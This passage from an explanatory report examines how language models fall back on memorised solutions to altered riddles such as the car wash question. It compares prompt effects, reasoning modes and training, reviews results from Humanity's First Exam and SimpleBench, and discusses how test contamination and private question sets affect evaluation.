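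| Prompt | Recommended driving | Mentioned that the car must be there | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Product prompt, first profile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product prompt, second profile | 6 | 7 | 2 |

In another 100 runs with the short prompt, the model recommended driving every time.

According to Jo, the long prompt makes the model answer before it reasons, because it contains instructions such as "Lead with specifics". In a separate manual test, the reply began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, which included the fact that the car had to be there, and ended with advice to drive. Jo also cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues in which strict output formats lowered reasoning performance by 10–30%. Such formats can have a similar effect if they make a model fill in the answer first.

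The counted runs fit this explanation less well than the manual test does. With the first profile, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there, so it missed the condition altogether rather than noticing it too late. With the second profile, four of the six correct answers didn't mention the condition either, although the program checked for fixed phrases and may have missed some mentions. Answering first could still be the cause if the model then shaped its reasoning to fit the word "walk".

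Unlike the short prompt, the long one also makes the model play a job candidate, supplies a work history and sets length guidelines. Jo didn't test a version without the answer-first instructions, or any prompt of intermediate length, so the study can't separate these influences. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it's unclear how much of the 100% came from the prompt and how much from the newer model.

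Both studies used one question and one family of models. The second study did not use extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode. With it on, the model would reason before starting its visible answer, so an instruction to lead with the answer might do less harm.

Neither study included a matched question for which walking is the right choice, so their results don't show whether the prompt improves selectivity. General instructions to think first rarely improved it on the CORE-100 pairs. Still, the second study is a good reason for developers to test such an instruction inside the full prompt they plan to use.

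### More reasoning effort

A reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem's conditions without a special prompt, but on altered problems it helped some models and hurt others. Newer models usually benefit from it, so it is a sensible setting to try first. A developer can check its effect by testing the model on a few altered problems from the intended use, with reasoning on and off.

### Training on altered problems

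Developers could also train models on altered problems. The main uncertainty is whether a model would learn to notice changes in general or only the kinds of change in its training examples.

Results on the sibling problems suggest that training fixes only the gaps it targets. Llama 3.1 8B still did poorly on the unpublished version after training on the published ones. On letter puzzles, training with a very small share of new examples repaired the failures. This shows that training can easily fix a known gap, but not that it fixes gaps nobody has thought of.

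Xie and colleagues' models got better at unseen knights-and-knaves puzzles. But they still did poorly on slightly altered versions of the puzzles they had memorised, so a gain in general skill doesn't by itself remove errors on near variants.

The training method may matter too. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to make minimal edits, reinforcement learning carried over to new kinds of bug much better than training the model to copy the smallest fixes. This result may not extend to near variants, because a preference for small edits applies to every bug in much the same way, while recognising that a riddle has lost its trick requires attention to the details of that riddle.

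None of these experiments trained a model on one kind of altered riddle and tested it on another. Such an experiment could train on riddles with changed numbers and removed premises, then test on riddles with swapped roles. It would also need the original riddles, because a model trained only on altered ones might stop looking for real tricks. Its score on near variants would then rise even though it read the details no more carefully.

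### Humanity's First Exam

How often strong models revert to familiar solutions depends heavily on the test and the settings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, always chose correctly in the CORE-100 pairs that resemble the car wash question, but with reasoning off it failed most of the Princeton study's altered riddles. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Two tests of easy questions include newer models, but neither measures how often they revert.

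*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, many of them about pictures. Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November 2026. Its questions form 136 families, each with one seed question and three variations. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions are grouped into families of four, and the models scored 100% on families when one success in repeated tries was enough. The strict measure requires a model to answer all four questions correctly in four attempts each, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the whole family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

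Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Astra's two figures also show how its errors are distributed. If every answer had the same 97.8% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of 16 right answers would be

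0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70.

Astra passed 92.4% of the families, so its errors must be concentrated in a few of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller models, which failed systematically on particular versions of some school mathematics templates. A model with a high average score can therefore still be unreliable on a few kinds of easy question.

The strict measure would be hard for people too. According to Faisal, four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the test kept only seed questions that at least three of them had answered correctly. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 out of 16 right only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher, but a person would not necessarily pass every family.

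The exam measures how reliably a model answers across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, not how often it falls back on a familiar solution. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, so the method that solves the original question also solves them. The questions are new, so they have no well-known solution for a model to fall back on. The scores also treat all wrong answers alike, whatever caused them.

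One category comes closer to testing reversion. Its 13 families test instructions "that require suppressing the model's natural output". But that output could be an ordinary habit of phrasing or formatting, as in *Inverse IFEval*, rather than the solution to a famous problem.

Most of the wrong answers (73%) came instead from errors in visual perception, including mistakes about position or direction and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors involving text and symbols, presumably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading.

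The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. In SaliTrap, the best-scoring models were among those used to select the questions. The new leaders' scores here don't have that problem, because the five models were older ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

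Small differences also affect how well models follow ordinary instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on "cousin prompts", which express similar requests with subtle differences, and found that performance dropped by up to 61.8%. That figure is the worst case, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not an estimate for current models.

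### SimpleBench and its human baseline

SimpleBench has more in common with altered riddles, because it includes trick questions as well as questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and its score is its average accuracy over five runs. Nine people who answered some of the questions averaged 83.7%.

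The best models have steadily approached that figure. SimpleBench gave an early score of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and its leaderboard of November 2025 had Gemini 3 Pro in first place. On 11 June 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko recorded that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
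| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| *Nine people* | 83.7% |

By 21 November 2026, SimpleBench had struck out its statement that people outperform every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle. This implies that a newer model has passed the human baseline. The last top score given in its introduction is Fable's 81.9%.

Even Fable's score differed from the human baseline of 83.7% by only about four questions out of 213. Nine people are too few to measure the human average that precisely, so it matters little whether a model scores just above or just below the baseline.

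The standard prompt may also help the models. It tells them to think step by step and describes them as experts who "always pick the most realistic answer". This is close to a warning about trick questions, and users rarely include one.

SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with familiar originals either, so a high score can't show that a model has stopped falling back on familiar solutions. A model that expects a trick in every question might do well on it, but the same expectation causes errors on riddles whose trick has been removed.

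### Why a famous variant stops working as a test

A successful test can quickly become well known, as the car wash question did. Jo traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. A Hacker News discussion drew 943 comments, and Ryan Allen published a set of tests to measure the failure across models. Training text gathered since then may contain the question, the answer "drive" and many explanations of why walking is wrong.

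At that point, the variant has its own canonical solution, and a model can give the right answer from memory. Its success no longer shows that it would notice a new change. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jo's first study dates from September 2025 and can't have learned the answer this way, but a later model might have. This makes progress on this question between model generations hard to interpret.

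A model could also fall back on the new solution where it doesn't fit. If it has learned that the answer to the car wash question is "drive", it may tell someone to drive there just to buy a gift card. Models did make this kind of error on CORE-100, though nobody has shown that public discussion of these questions caused it.

Testers can slow this process by keeping questions private. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of the exam's 544 questions are private and that the models have no internet access during the test. *Simple Bench* (SimpleBench, 2024) described its questions as fully private, though the project now also offers a public set.

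When questions are private, outsiders can't check the answers. Readers can find the faulty answer keys in ReasoningTrap, for example, only because those problems are public. Humanity's First Exam publishes 112 of its questions for inspection. Those questions could also help to detect contamination, since a model that improves on them but not on comparable private ones has probably learned them. Even private questions aren't fully secret, because testers usually have to send them to the company that runs a commercial model.

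Another approach is to keep writing new questions. Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Programs can generate some puzzles, such as those about knights and knaves. But when questions are chosen because the latest models fail them, each edition is harder than the last, so scores from different editions can't show whether models are improving.

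A test of reversion needs new variants of problems that models already know well. Testers can reuse the same public originals, but they write a new edit for each round and keep it private until the models have answered. They can then calculate the reversion rate for each round.
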